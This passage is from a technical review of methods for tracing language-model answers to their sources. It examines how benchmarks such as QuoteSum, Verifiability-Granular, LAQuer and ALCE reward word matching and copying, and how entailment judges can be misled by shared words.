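In the separate test of finding the copied words, hidden-state matching had an F1 of 0.96 on QuoteSum, and GPT-4 had 0.90. On Verifiability-Granular, all three models in the table had an F1 of 0.84, and GPT-4 had 0.79.

A rule that never looks at the document can get the same 0.84. Suppose a share p of all answer tokens is copied, and the rule marks every token as copied. Its precision is p, because that share of the marked tokens is correct. Its recall is 1, because it misses nothing. Therefore

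F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

The models had a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.73. Since they marked nearly every token as copied, their precision must be close to the share of tokens that were copied. If that share is 0.73, marking every token as copied gives an F1 score of about 1.46 / 1.73 = 0.84.

Phukan and colleagues themselves note that marking all tokens as copied gives the best F1 on this dataset, so they also plotted precision against recall at different thresholds. By that comparison, their method was about as good as GPT-4. GPT-4's F1 was lower partly because it was more selective in marking words as copied. Its precision was slightly higher, at 0.76, but its recall was only 0.83.

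The same problem may affect QuoteSum. In the answer about wind turbines, p is 53 / 61 = 0.87, so marking every word would score 0.93. Marking every word would match the method's 0.96 on the whole dataset if p were about 0.92. The researchers don't report p for the whole dataset, so it is unclear how much of the 0.96 comes from the method.

The figure of 0.73 is also a poor measure of how much the 2023 search engines copied, because the researchers kept only the statements that one source sentence supported.

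### What word identity can achieve

The strongest evidence that QuoteSum mostly tests string matching comes from layer 0, the stage before a model has processed the text. In the larger models that Phukan and colleagues tested, a token's representation at layer 0 depends only on which token it is, so "Paris" has the same representation in every sentence. If a document contains an exact copy of a span, a window over that copy has the same average representation as the span, and their cosine similarity is 1. Matching at layer 0 is close to a search for identical words, except that it ignores their order.

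On QuoteSum's training set, the larger models were most accurate at layer 0. Their accuracy then fell, and rose slightly again in the middle and later layers. Phukan and colleagues attribute the high accuracy at layer 0 to the many examples that exact matching can resolve unambiguously. They excluded layer 0 when choosing the best layer for these models because it favours exact matches. The hidden-state scores in the table therefore come from layers that also contain information about context, although word identity alone was more accurate on the training set.

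The way Schuster and colleagues selected passages probably makes exact matching easier. For the computer-generated questions, they dropped a passage if its short answer also occurred in a passage ranked above it. They did this to avoid duplicate answers, but as a result, the key phrase of an answer will often occur in only one of the passages.

A simple calculation shows how far string search could get. Suppose a share u of the spans occurs in just one passage, the other spans occur in m passages each, and the search picks at random among those. Its expected accuracy is

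accuracy = u + (1 − u) / m

If four in five spans were unique and the rest each occurred in two passages, string search would score 0.8 + 0.2 / 2 = 0.9, about the same as GPT-4. The actual share of unique spans in QuoteSum is unknown. BM25 is only a partial substitute for string search because it scores whole passages by the words they share with the span, even if those words aren't adjacent.

Hidden states are useful for attribution when the same string appears more than once. Phukan and colleagues collected the QuoteSum test examples in which the correct string occurs several times in different sources. On these examples, the early layers did worse than a random choice among the occurrences. Accuracy rose after the early layers and peaked in the middle layers for Mistral-7B and Llama-70B and in the later layers for Llama-7B. Because the strings are identical, the models must have used the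 surrounding text to distinguish them.

Accuracy was higher for spans near the end of an answer than for those near the beginning, which gives further support. The models read from left to right, so they have more context for each word by the end of an answer. Position should affect a plain string search much less.

### Later methods on the same answers

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024) used attention weights instead of hidden states in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*. For each token in a span, their method takes the two document tokens that receive the most attention. It combines these across the span, removes isolated tokens, and picks the passage with the highest total.

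They then dealt with the limits of reading from left to right. In their example, a company earned "one million dollars" in 2012. The year could identify the right source, but it comes later in the sentence, so the model hasn't read it when processing "one". The method therefore uses a grammar-analysis program to find the verb that governs the span and the words attached to that verb, then adds the evidence for all of them.

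*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores each token in the document with a numerical summary of the words before it. For a token in the answer, it looks up the ten document tokens whose preceding words are most similar to those before the answer token, and divides the credit among them.

For any set S of document tokens, let v(S) be 1 if the token in S with the most similar preceding words is identical to the answer token, and 0 otherwise. The credit for a document token z is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

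credit(z) = average of v(S with z) − v(S)

The average covers all the orders in which one could add the tokens, and S is the set already present when z joins it.

Suppose the answer token is "1932" and the document contains two candidates, "1931" and "1932", with "1931" in the more similar context. If "1932" is added first, v rises from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 when "1931" is added. If "1931" is added first, v stays at 0 throughout. Averaged over the two orders, the credit is 0.5 for "1932" and −0.5 for "1931".

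Only an identical token can receive positive credit. If the document has "doctor" where the answer has "physician", the word "doctor" gets zero or less, however similar the contexts are. A reworded phrase can get credit only for the words it shares with the source. Xiao and colleagues say the method doesn't extend to images because it relies on exact matches between tokens.

| Method | Model | QuoteSum | Verifiability-Granular |
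|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, as Phukan and colleagues reported | Llama-7B | 87.5% | 77.3% |
| Hidden states, re-run by Ding and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 77.1% | 64.5% |
| Hidden states, re-run by Xiao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 70.8% |
| Attention, without grammar analysis | Llama-2-7B | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Attention, with grammar analysis | Llama-2-7B | 94.0% | 78.2% |
| Attention, with grammar analysis | Qwen2-7B | 93.3% | 84.6% |
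| TokenShapley | Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5% | 82.2% |
| TokenShapley | Mistral-7B | 92.2% | 84.8% |

TokenShapley scores near the top on both collections, although it can't match a word with its synonym. A method can therefore score well on them without being able to trace rewording.

Grammar analysis improved the attention method by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the words around a span help to identify its source. String matching could still explain the gain. In a semi-extractive answer, the neighbouring words often come from the same passage, so a string search that included them, which Ding and colleagues did not test, might improve just as much.

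The size of TokenShapley's lead depends on the source of the baseline figures. On Verifiability-Granular with Mistral-7B, it beat the re-run of hidden-state matching by 13.5 points but the originally reported score by only 7. Xiao and colleagues suggest that slight errors in where spans begin and end hurt hidden-state matching. Across both teams' tests on this dataset, three of five re-runs of hidden-state matching scored below the 68.2% that Phukan and colleagues had reported for BM25. These comparisons are rough because the teams used different models and settings, but hidden-state matching's original advantage over word matching seems to depend on the set-up.

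None of the three teams reports an exact string search on QuoteSum or Verifiability-Granular. Xiao and colleagues come closest, with a third dataset in which the task is to look up a key among random keys and values. They note that exact matching would score 100% on this dataset, and use it to test whether attribution methods can do the same. TokenShapley scored 100%, while hidden-state matching scored 91% with one model and 73% with another. An exact string search on the two main collections would show how much any of these methods improves on simple matching.

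### Newer benchmarks

Some of the newest benchmarks also use exact copies as labels. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) introduces a benchmark for attribution in long documents with text and images. Its gold text spans are exact substrings of the source, so the evaluation omits the usual check of whether one text entails another, which would add variance without better separating the methods. This is sensible for those labels, but the main scores don't test how a method handles a paraphrase.

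*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still uses QuoteSum and adds SEMAeroSQuAD, a dataset for technical fields where mistakes can be dangerous. The researchers took its questions about aeronautics and space from an older collection and turned the extractive answers into semi-extractive ones.

*DocAttriBench* (2026), a benchmark for questions about document images, uses a model to reword the mostly extractive answers of existing datasets. The attribution step then searches for the part of the image that each answer depends on. Before filtering, accuracy was similar for both forms, though slightly higher for the extractive answers. After filtering, it was consistently higher for the reworded answers. Because filtering changes which examples remain, this doesn't show that reworded answers are easier to attribute. *DocAttriBench* presents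 the rewording mainly as a way to make the annotations more uniform and reliable.

### How much reference answers reuse their sources

Datasets made for other purposes also contain a great deal of copied wording. In *Nash Equilibrium Text*, Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2026) compared the reference answers in three question-answering datasets with the text given to a model. They used 300 answerable questions from CLAPNQ, whose annotators were told to copy and paste, and 500 biomedical questions from PubMedQA. They also used 1,814 questions with answers of at least five tokens from CoQA, in which the questions form a conversation about a passage.

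| Measure | CLAPNQ | PubMedQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens that occur in the text | 97.6% | 60.0% | 99.1% |
| Pairs of neighbouring words that don't occur in the text | 10.9% | 76.8% | 6.5% |
| Answers that are one continuous span of the text | 4.0% | 0.0% | 79.8% |
| Longest shared run, as a share of the answer | 53.7% | 12.8% | 91.9% |
| F1 for copying the best single sentence | 67.6 | 34.7 | 45.0 |

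CoQA's answers are mostly extractive. CLAPNQ's answers contain almost as many words from the text, but each usually draws on two or three sentences. Only PubMedQA's answers are close to abstractive. Each reference answer is the conclusion the researchers wrote for their own abstract, and the model sees only the rest of the abstract. The conclusions average 39 words, so a longest shared run of 12.8% of that length is about five words.

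Copying can score well when the reference is itself copied. On CLAPNQ, submitting the entire passage as the answer would score an F1 of 50.7. The best score in the main comparison, which included only models not trained for this task, was 38.0. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because their answers had to be exactly as long as the reference, while the copied passage could keep its full length. Copying the single best sentence scored even higher, but choosing that sentence required looking at the reference.

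PubMedQA has many reworded reference answers, but they can't yet serve as an attribution test because the dataset's labels are only "yes", "no" and "maybe" and don't identify the sentences that support a conclusion. Finding those sentences by shared words would make the labels depend on copying again. It would also often fail, because about half of the answers have fewer than half of their content words anywhere in the abstract.

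### Easy tests and unrepresentative answers

Critics could make two separate complaints about QuoteSum and Verifiability-Granular: that they are too easy, and that they contain the wrong kind of answer.

QuoteSum looks easy. Most questions come with only two or three passages, so even a random guess would often be right, and word identity alone was the best guide on its training set. Schuster and colleagues designed the task of writing an answer and checked that a trivial strategy would not work for it. Copying the first few sentences of every passage scored at most 34 on their combined scale, compared with 79 for their best trained model. The trivial strategy for attribution is a string search, which still needs the same kind of check.

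Verifiability-Granular is harder. BM25 gets about a third of the examples wrong, and the best method still scores seven points below people. Adding more passages that repeat the same strings would make either collection harder and a better test of whether a method uses context.

Harder examples would not fix the choice of answers, however. Let c be the share of statements in a product's answers that are copied, A a method's accuracy on copied statements, and B its accuracy on reworded ones. Then

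overall accuracy = c × A + (1 − c) × B

Both collections measure accuracy only on copied statements. If that accuracy is 0.90 and half of the statements are copied, the overall accuracy could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95, depending on the accuracy on statements that aren't copied. If 90% are copied, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 0.91.

Copied spans are thus a fair sample if models copy nearly everything, and Phukan and colleagues chose them because they had seen models answer this way. The available counts don't support such a high value of c in general. For example, the typical Llama-3-8B answer that Long and colleagues measured was not mostly copied sentences.

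Ding and colleagues acknowledge that both collections cover only verbatim spans. They add that models chose the spans to trace, while in practice a reader would choose them. Measuring B requires answers in new words, such as those in the paraphrased version of QuoteSum that Phukan and colleagues made. *LAQuer* (2025) lets readers select the part of an answer they want to trace.

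## Attribution methods tried on reworded answers

QuoteSum and Verifiability-Granular label only copied spans, so Phukan and colleagues also made a reworded version of QuoteSum. They gave GPT-4 the passages, the question and the human-written answer, with brackets around the copied spans, and told it to paraphrase the bracketed words but leave names and other entities unchanged. Each reworded span kept its original label, and they again tested whether the methods identified the passage it came from.

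| Method | Original QuoteSum | Paraphrased QuoteSum | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 75.72% | 73.99% | −1.73 |
| GTR | 72.57% | 71.79% | −0.78 |
| MonoT5 | 89.24% | 88.46% | −0.78 |
| Hidden states of Llama-7B | 87.51% | 85.74% | −1.77 |
| Hidden states of Mistral-7B | 89.95% | 87.06% | −2.89 |
| Hidden states of Yi-6B | 89.24% | 86.99% | −2.25 |
| Hidden states of OPT-350m | 75.29% | 71.18% | −4.11 |

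Phukan and colleagues concluded that all methods lost nearly the same amount of accuracy and that the paraphrases were probably too easy to be informative. The losses are small but not quite equal. Mistral-7B's error rate rose by more than a quarter, from 10.1% to 12.9%, while MonoT5's rose by only 7%. Hidden-state matching may therefore depend somewhat more on exact wording than MonoT5 does. The published results don't include GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so neither method can be compared with prompted models.

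### How a name identifies the passage

Keeping the names made the test easy because QuoteSum's passages are often about different people or works. For example, one of three passages for the question about who plays the Beast in *Beauty and the Beast* might contain the phrase "Ron Perlman as Vincent, a noble man-beast". Following its instructions, GPT-4 might paraphrase this as "Ron Perlman in the part of Vincent, an honourable creature". Most of the descriptive words are new, but if only one passage mentions Perlman, a search for his name still finds that passage.

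BM25 takes advantage of this by giving rare words more weight. In a common version of the formula, the weight of a word that occurs in n of N passages is

weight = ln( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

With three passages, a name that occurs in one has a weight of 0.98 and a word that occurs in all three has a weight of 0.13, so "Perlman" counts about seven times as much as a word like "Beast". The paraphrase "the star of the 1980s television version" would be harder to trace, because a method would have to connect the description with the right series.

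The paraphrases keep names, as people usually do when they reword a sentence, so they are realistic in that respect. But a name is much less useful for identifying the source when all the candidate passages are about the same person or event. In a set of news articles about one court nominee, for example, the nominee's name appears in almost every article.

### Single facts in long sources

*LAQuer* describes a harder test, in which a reader selects a fact in an answer and a method must find the words in the sources that support it. In one example, an answer about labels on genetically modified food includes the sentence "They deserve to know what they are eating", referring to consumers. The supporting sentence in the source is "They have a right to know what is in their food". The two sentences share only a few common words.

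The researchers used 65 sets of news articles for a model to summarise, and 45 questions with web pages from the 2023 audit of search engines. To simulate a reader's selections, they had GPT-4o split each output sentence into single facts, 2.6 on average, and sampled ten facts per output. GPT-4o then rewrote each selection as a sentence that made sense by itself, for example by replacing "they" with "consumers".

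They compared two ways of finding the support, prompting GPT-4o to copy the supporting words from the sources and hidden-state matching. They rebuilt the second method with Llama-3.1-8B because Phukan and colleagues had not released their code. They then used AutoAIS, the automatic test of support, to check whether the words each method returned supported the fact. The table also gives the score for returning all the text available to the method.

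| Output | Text available to the method | All of that text | Prompted GPT-4o | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | All source documents | 82.2 | 62.5 | 18.0 |
| News summaries | Documents cited by the model | 67.4 | 55.8 | 15.5 |
| News summaries | Short passages chosen before writing | 80.3 | 71.5 | 28.6 |
| Long answers | All source documents | 69.5 | 65.1 | 19.0 |
| Long answers | Documents cited by the model | 50.8 | 56.8 | 13.0 |
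| Long answers | Short passages chosen before writing | 88.0 | 83.0 | 46.6 |

Hidden-state matching did best when the model had first chosen short passages and then written its answer from them. In that case, the search for each fact in a long answer covered an average of 43 content words instead of more than 4,600. But the outputs also differed, because the model had written each sentence from a few selected passages. Its wording may have been closer to the source, which would make the facts easier to trace.

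Prompting was also unreliable. The researchers checked 20 examples of each type by hand, using the facts rewritten to stand alone. GPT-4o's selections supported 39% of the facts from summaries and 59.5% of those from long answers, while the complete sources supported more than 90%. The researchers didn't check the hidden-state results by hand.

In one failure, a summary sentence said that the next Supreme Court term would address "several contentious issues". GPT-4o returned passages about union fees, affirmative action and abortion clinics, which support that phrase, but it left out the words that identify the court. Hidden-state matching returned a passage about the court's new term and an unrelated sentence about Lois Lerner, a former tax official. "Several contentious issues" condenses a list, so no short passage in the source has the same meaning.

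### Why rewording may not explain the low scores

The gap between the 18% and 19% in *LAQuer* and the 77% that Phukan and colleagues reported on Verifiability-Granular may not be due to rewording alone, because the two tests also differ in what counts as a correct answer. On Verifiability-Granular, a method is right if its best match lies anywhere in the correct sentence, whereas in *LAQuer* the returned words themselves have to support the whole fact. A window that starts in the right place but stops too early would therefore be counted as correct only on Verifiability-Granular.

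Source length is a less convincing explanation, at least for the summaries. For these, hidden-state matching returned an average of 28 content words from about 1,680, or one in 60. This is close to the ratio on Verifiability-Granular, where it chose one sentence from about 69. For the long answers, it returned about one word in 186, so the search was much harder.

The choice of model doesn't explain the fall by itself either, since Xiao and colleagues had reached 70.8% on Verifiability-Granular using hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B. But it does affect the comparison with prompting, because GPT-4o is a much stronger model.

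The choice of layer may matter more. *LAQuer* used hidden states from layer 5 because early layers had worked best in Phukan and colleagues' test of detecting copied words. But early layers had done worse than chance at a different task, finding the right source for a repeated string. Ding and colleagues used a middle layer when they re-ran the method. An early layer mostly represents which word a token is, so it is a poor choice for matching "deserve" with "have a right".

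The researchers also kept the method's similarity threshold for copied tokens, here 0.7, which can remove paraphrases as well as glue text. When the source was only a few short passages, the method returned nothing for 21% of the facts in news summaries, compared with 0.4% for prompting. This problem is harder to notice with long documents, because almost any word will resemble something in them.

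Rewording probably contributed to the low scores, but *LAQuer* doesn't report how many facts were copied and how many were reworded, so the size of the effect is unknown. Running the same method, using a middle layer, on copied and reworded versions of the same facts would separate the effect of wording from that of the rest of the set-up.

### A smaller gap on other data

In *Decomposition-Enhanced Training for Post-Hoc Attributions in Language Models*, Balasubramaniam, Basu and colleagues (2025) tested hidden states, an attention head and prompted models on the same answers. Two of their datasets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, have short extractive answers that depend on several passages. The answers in the other two, QASPER (questions about research papers) and the 2023 search-engine audit, are longer and are partly copied and partly reworded. Scores are F1 percentages for finding exactly the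 source sentences in the gold labels.

| Method | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | QASPER | Search-engine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 38.4 | 39.0 | 33.0 | 37.0 |
| Attention head | 41.0 | 40.0 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 67.1 | 55.2 | 21.1 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 53.7 | 59.5 | 38.2 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 38.0 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted | 80.2 | 75.1 | 47.8 | 40.2 |

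Here hidden-state matching scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on the search-engine answers, although GPT-4o had scored more than three times as high in *LAQuer*. The methods' scores were also much closer on QASPER. This suggests that hidden states can be useful for at least some reworded answers, and that the particular set-up in *LAQuer* lowered their scores.

Among the smaller models, scores fell more for prompting than for hidden-state matching between the first two datasets and the last two. Prompted Llama-3.1-8B did better than hidden-state matching on the short answers and worse on the longer ones. But the datasets differ in their documents, questions and labels as well as their wording, so these results don't show how much rewording alone reduces either method's scores.

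Balasubramaniam and colleagues also tested summaries of government reports, using GPT-4.1 as the judge because there were no gold labels. Individual sentences picked by GPT-4o scored 0.83 for support, and those picked by matching hidden states scored 0.61. When the judge considered each method's sentences together, the scores were much closer, at 0.66 and 0.62. GPT-4o's choices were more precise, but hidden-state matching found nearly as much of the evidence.

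### Answers sorted by shared words

The clearest evidence on word matching comes from *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which grouped answers by how many words they shared with the correct passage. The study used 1,375 answers from QASA, a collection of questions about research papers in which people had marked the supporting passages. Each method ranked the available passages and was scored on how often it put a marked passage first. A random choice would score 3%.

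Across all the answers, BM25 scored 69%. The two versions of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, scored 74% and 76% when prompted. On the half of the answers with more shared vocabulary, BM25 and Gemma both scored 88%. On the quarter with the least shared vocabulary, Gemma scored 53% and BM25 scored 31%.

These figures also allow an estimate for the remaining quarter. If x is BM25's accuracy there, then

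0.5 × 0.88 + 0.25 × x + 0.25 × 0.31 = 0.69

which gives x ≈ 0.69. BM25's accuracy thus falls from 88% to about 69% and then to 31% as the overlap decreases. A benchmark made only from the high-overlap half would have shown no difference between Gemma and a formula that counts words.

Rewording explains only part of BM25's 57-point fall. Gemma fell by 35 points on the same answers, so some of these questions may be harder in other ways. For example, a one-word answer can share at most one word with any passage, even if it is copied. The 22-point difference between the two methods in the lowest quarter is better evidence of what is lost by counting words instead of reading.

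Prompted models also vary a great deal. Two Qwen3.6 models scored only 51% and 52% over all the answers, well below BM25. A prompted model has an advantage on reworded text only if it can search reliably. Goo and colleagues didn't include hidden-state matching or a general embedding model, so it isn't known how either method's score would change with overlap on these answers.

### Similar passages that contradict the answer

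Contradicting an answer can make a passage resemble it. Goo and colleagues illustrated this with SciFact, a set of scientific claims with passages that support or refute them. They measured the Jaccard similarity between claims and passages, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The averages for supporting and refuting passages were close, at 0.064 for one kind and 0.055 for the other, so BM25 could easily return a passage that refutes the claim.

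Goo and colleagues therefore have BM25 propose a passage and a separate model check whether it supports the claim. The checking model gave supporting passages an average score of 0.83 and refuting passages 0.50. Such a check can also misjudge a paraphrase. In an example from *SEVA* (2026), which describes a model trained to verify claims, the claim is that a policy was meant "to reduce emissions", and the source gives the policy's goal as "lowering greenhouse gas output". The model rejected the claim because "emissions" is a broader term, although the gold label was "supported".

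Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a whole sentence as a list of numbers, have a similar weakness. In *Where did you get that?*, B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) used them to find sources for human-written summaries of news articles. Three analysts judged the results for 30 summary sentences and found better support in the sentences chosen by embeddings than in those chosen by a model trained to recognise entailment.

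When each method could return only one sentence, analysts marked 10% of the embedding results as contradicting the summary, and none of the entailment model's. Some of the contradictions came from articles written at different times, because the known facts about an event had changed between them. Two reports of the same event can have very similar embeddings even if they give different numbers of casualties.

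### Paraphrased extracts and free summaries

B and colleagues also compared two kinds of machine-written summary. For one, GPT-3.5 summarised the documents freely. For the other, a program extracted important sentences and GPT-3.5 rewrote them as a readable paragraph. The researchers used embeddings to search for the sources of both, and analysts judged the top three sentences returned for each summary sentence.

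The paraphrased extracts were easier to attribute for news articles, reports on cyber threats and posts about disasters. The analysts found full support for at least 74% of the sentences in the extracts for the news articles and cyber reports, and 59% for the disaster posts, which included fragments of social media text.

This might suggest that a sentence that rewords one source sentence is easier to trace than one that condenses many, but the search was also easier for the paraphrased extracts because the candidates came only from the extract. For news, the extract typically had about five sentences, and the analysts saw three of them. A random choice of three from five would include any particular sentence 60% of the time. B and colleagues would need to search the full documents for both kinds of summary to find out how much the way they were written matters.

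Some RAG systems shorten the retrieved documents before the model sees them, which can also change the wording. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied answers that cite these shortened texts. With RECOMP, a compressor that writes a summary, 86% of the citations were correct when an entailment model compared the answer with the summary, but only 12% were correct when a program tried to trace the summary back to the original documents.

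The program took the ten source sentences that shared the most words with the summary and kept any that entailed it on their own. A paraphrase with few shared words might not reach the top ten, and a summary sentence based on two source sentences might fail because neither was enough alone. Because of these problems, which Mody acknowledges, the 12% is not an estimate of how many answers the original documents support.

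Results from a second compressor suggest that rewording is not the only cause. LLMLingua-2 deletes words from the documents without replacing them, so every remaining word is copied. The program still found a source for only 40% of LLMLingua-2's shortened texts, compared with 41% of RECOMP's summaries. The share of citations that were correct fell from 53% when checked against the shortened text to 10% when checked against the originals. Deleting words can make text hard to interpret, and an entailment model may reject it even if every word comes from the right sentence.

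### Sentences that draw on several passages

Conclusions that combine several passages cause a different problem, because a method may find one correct source and stop. If an answer needs k source sentences and a method returns just one of them, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/k. The highest possible F1 is then

F1 = 2 × 1 × (1/k) / (1 + 1/k) = 2 / (k + 1)

This is 0.67 for two sentences and 0.5 for three. On MuSiQue, hidden-state matching had 71% precision but only 26% recall, as expected from a method that returns too few sentences. GPT-4o had the same problem, with 98% precision and 24% recall. GPT-4.1-mini cited more sentences and had 70% recall, with precision still at 94%.

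The attention-head method of Basu and colleagues also became less accurate as questions needed more steps. For Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA, its average F1 was 0.59 on questions with one step and 0.43 on those with five. Far fewer questions had many steps, so the decline is only approximate.

One remedy is to split the answer into separate claims before looking for sources. Balasubramaniam and colleagues give the example of whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The answer, "Yes, both were American", contains neither name. Their prompt tells the model to write "Scott Derrickson is an American director" and "Ed Wood is an American filmmaker", and then find a source for each. Splitting the answer restores the names and much of the sources' wording, which makes the search easier.

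Requiring GPT-4.1-mini to split the answer raised F1 from 69.6 to 80.2 on MuSiQue, from 60.8 to 75.1 on HotpotQA and from 27.2 to 40.2 on the search-engine answers. On QASPER, F1 fell slightly, from 49.1 to 47.8. The comparison is fairly well controlled, because the model also reasoned step by step when it did not have to split the answer.

Balasubramaniam and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this, which raised its average F1 from 41 to 64. Much of the training data came from the same four collections as the test questions, so some of the gain may not carry over to other data. But the trained model also improved on summaries of government reports and scientific papers, which it had not been trained on.

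*Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension* (2024), an earlier study, found a similar difference between methods. Search methods were good at finding one supporting sentence, but a system that split the answer and tested combinations of sentences for entailment did better when several predictions counted. The researchers took this as a reason to build datasets with highly abstractive long answers.

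### Answers in another language

Translation removes nearly all shared words except names and numbers, so it could be a strict test of whether an attribution method can match text by meaning. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) examined systems that answer in the user's language from passages that may be in another language. Some answers that exactly matched the reference answer had no supporting passage, while some that were worded differently from it did. The study measured whether a system's passages supported its answers, but did not compare methods for tracing a translated phrase to its source.

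Phukan and colleagues tried hidden-state matching on a Spanish phrase that a model had written from an English document, and the method appeared to find the phrase's source. They present this result as a sign of the method's potential, but they published only one such example, which is not enough to estimate how often the method would succeed.

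## Automatic judges of support and answers that copy

*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that human checking cost about one dollar per example in the 2023 audit of search engines. Most published citation scores therefore come from a model that judges whether the cited source supports the claim.

AutoAIS automatically checks whether "According to P, s" holds. It uses an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. The score is the share of an answer's sentences that follow from the passages they cite. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) describes AutoAIS as similar to citation recall, one of the main measures in the ALCE benchmark. *LAQuer* used AutoAIS for its attribution scores.

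### Citation recall and precision in ALCE

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE as the first benchmark to score cited answers automatically. A system has to search a collection of 100-word passages, write an answer and cite up to three passages per sentence. The judge is TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters.

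Let φ(text, s) be 1 if TRUE decides that the text entails sentence s, and 0 if not. A sentence has a recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and

φ(all its cited passages joined together, s) = 1

Precision applies to single citations. A citation c counts as correct if its sentence has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if both of these hold:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other cited passages joined together, s) = 1

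The two passages for the Octavia Butler question can serve as an example. Passage 1 is about *Survivor*, and passage 2 is about *Patternmaster*. The answer below is invented, and the example assumes that passage 2 does not mention *Survivor*.

| Sentence | Passages cited | Recall | Correct citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler published *Patternmaster* in 1976. | 2 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| *Survivor* came out in 1978. | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
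| Both novels won prizes. | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and citation precision is 2/4, or 0.5. The second sentence loses a point on precision because passage 1 alone supports it and passage 2 contributes nothing.

Joining the passages allows for sentences that combine sources. The sentence "*Survivor* came out two years after *Patternmaster*" would lose its support if either passage were removed, so both citations would count as correct. In principle, the measures also work for reworded and combined answers, provided the judge can make the inference.

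### Copying a passage instead of answering

A passage almost always entails a sentence that it contains word for word, so an answer that copies a retrieved passage and cites it will get nearly perfect recall and precision. Neither formula includes the question, so a system asked for Butler's first novel could return the passage about *Survivor* without lowering either score.

The question is deliberately left out of the judge's input. Yue and colleagues point out that whether a reference supports an answer is separate from whether the answer responds to the question. Including the question can also cause errors. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) found in *AttributionBench* that GPT-3.5, used as a judge, sometimes rejected a supported claim because the evidence did not precisely address the question.

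Copying can also hide a mistake. If the writer of the example answer adds k copied sentences, each with a correct citation, recall becomes

(2 + k) / (3 + k)

Seven copied sentences would raise it from 0.67 to 0.9, with the invented prizes still in the answer.

ALCE has two other scores to guard against this. Fluency comes from MAUVE, a measure of how closely a set of texts resembles human writing. Correctness depends on the dataset. For ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several short answers each, it is the share of those short answers that appear word for word in the response. Gao and colleagues tested two ways of cheating on ASQA:

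| Response | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, answering from five passages | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 |
| The top passage, copied whole | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 |
| The first two sentences of the top passage | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 |

They conclude that ALCE is robust to these shortcuts because one of the other two scores drops each time. The two-sentence copy does lose more than half of the correctness score. But copying the whole passage lowers correctness by only about five points, which still leaves it above Vicuna-13B, an open model that scored 31.9 with three passages. Only the fluency score clearly penalizes copying the whole passage.

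The fluency score, MAUVE, is a weak safeguard against copying. The copied passage scores low because it is much longer than a human answer, which averages 65 words on ASQA. Gao and colleagues describe MAUVE as sensitive to length and style and use it mainly as a sanity check. They did not test an answer of human length copied from the most relevant sentences of several passages, which might do well on all three scores.

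The safeguard is stronger on the "Explain Like I'm Five" questions, where correctness is the share of three claims from a human answer that the response entails. On this measure, the copied top passage scored 3.0 and GPT-3.5 scored 12.0. Rouge-L, the older word-based measure, gave them similar scores of 19.1 and 20.6.

Gao and colleagues compared TRUE with human annotators, who agreed with it on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. Agreement fell when the system used TRUE to choose its answers. On ASQA, picking the best of four GPT-3.5 answers by automatic citation recall raised automatic recall by 8.6 points, but recall as judged by people rose by only 4.6 points. Training or selecting a model with such a judge can therefore raise its score more than it improves how well the citations support the answers.

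### Entailment models and shared words

A judge is correct to accept copied sentences. But accepting them because of the shared words would be a serious fault, since the judge would then also accept false sentences made of the same words, such as "Butler's first novel was 'Crossover'".

Early entailment models tended to mistake shared words for entailment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS, in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", but a model that only checks for shared words would label the pair as entailment. The paper tested four models, including BERT, then one of the best. They were nearly always right when the first sentence entailed the second. When it did not, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although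 guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object.

The training data favored this shortcut. All four models had trained on MNLI, in which McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples where the word-sharing rule gives the right answer and 261 where it doesn't. A model that followed the rule would have been right on 89% of these examples.

HANS also covers clauses copied out of context. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the words "the artist slept" but does not entail them. This error is particularly relevant to semi-extractive answers because their writers copy spans from longer sentences. BERT rejected such clauses only about half the time when they followed "if" or a similar word.

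Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found the same weakness in models that decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. Their dataset has 108,463 sentence pairs that share many words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models trained on earlier data were less than 40% accurate on it, but adding PAWS examples to their training raised their accuracy to 85%.

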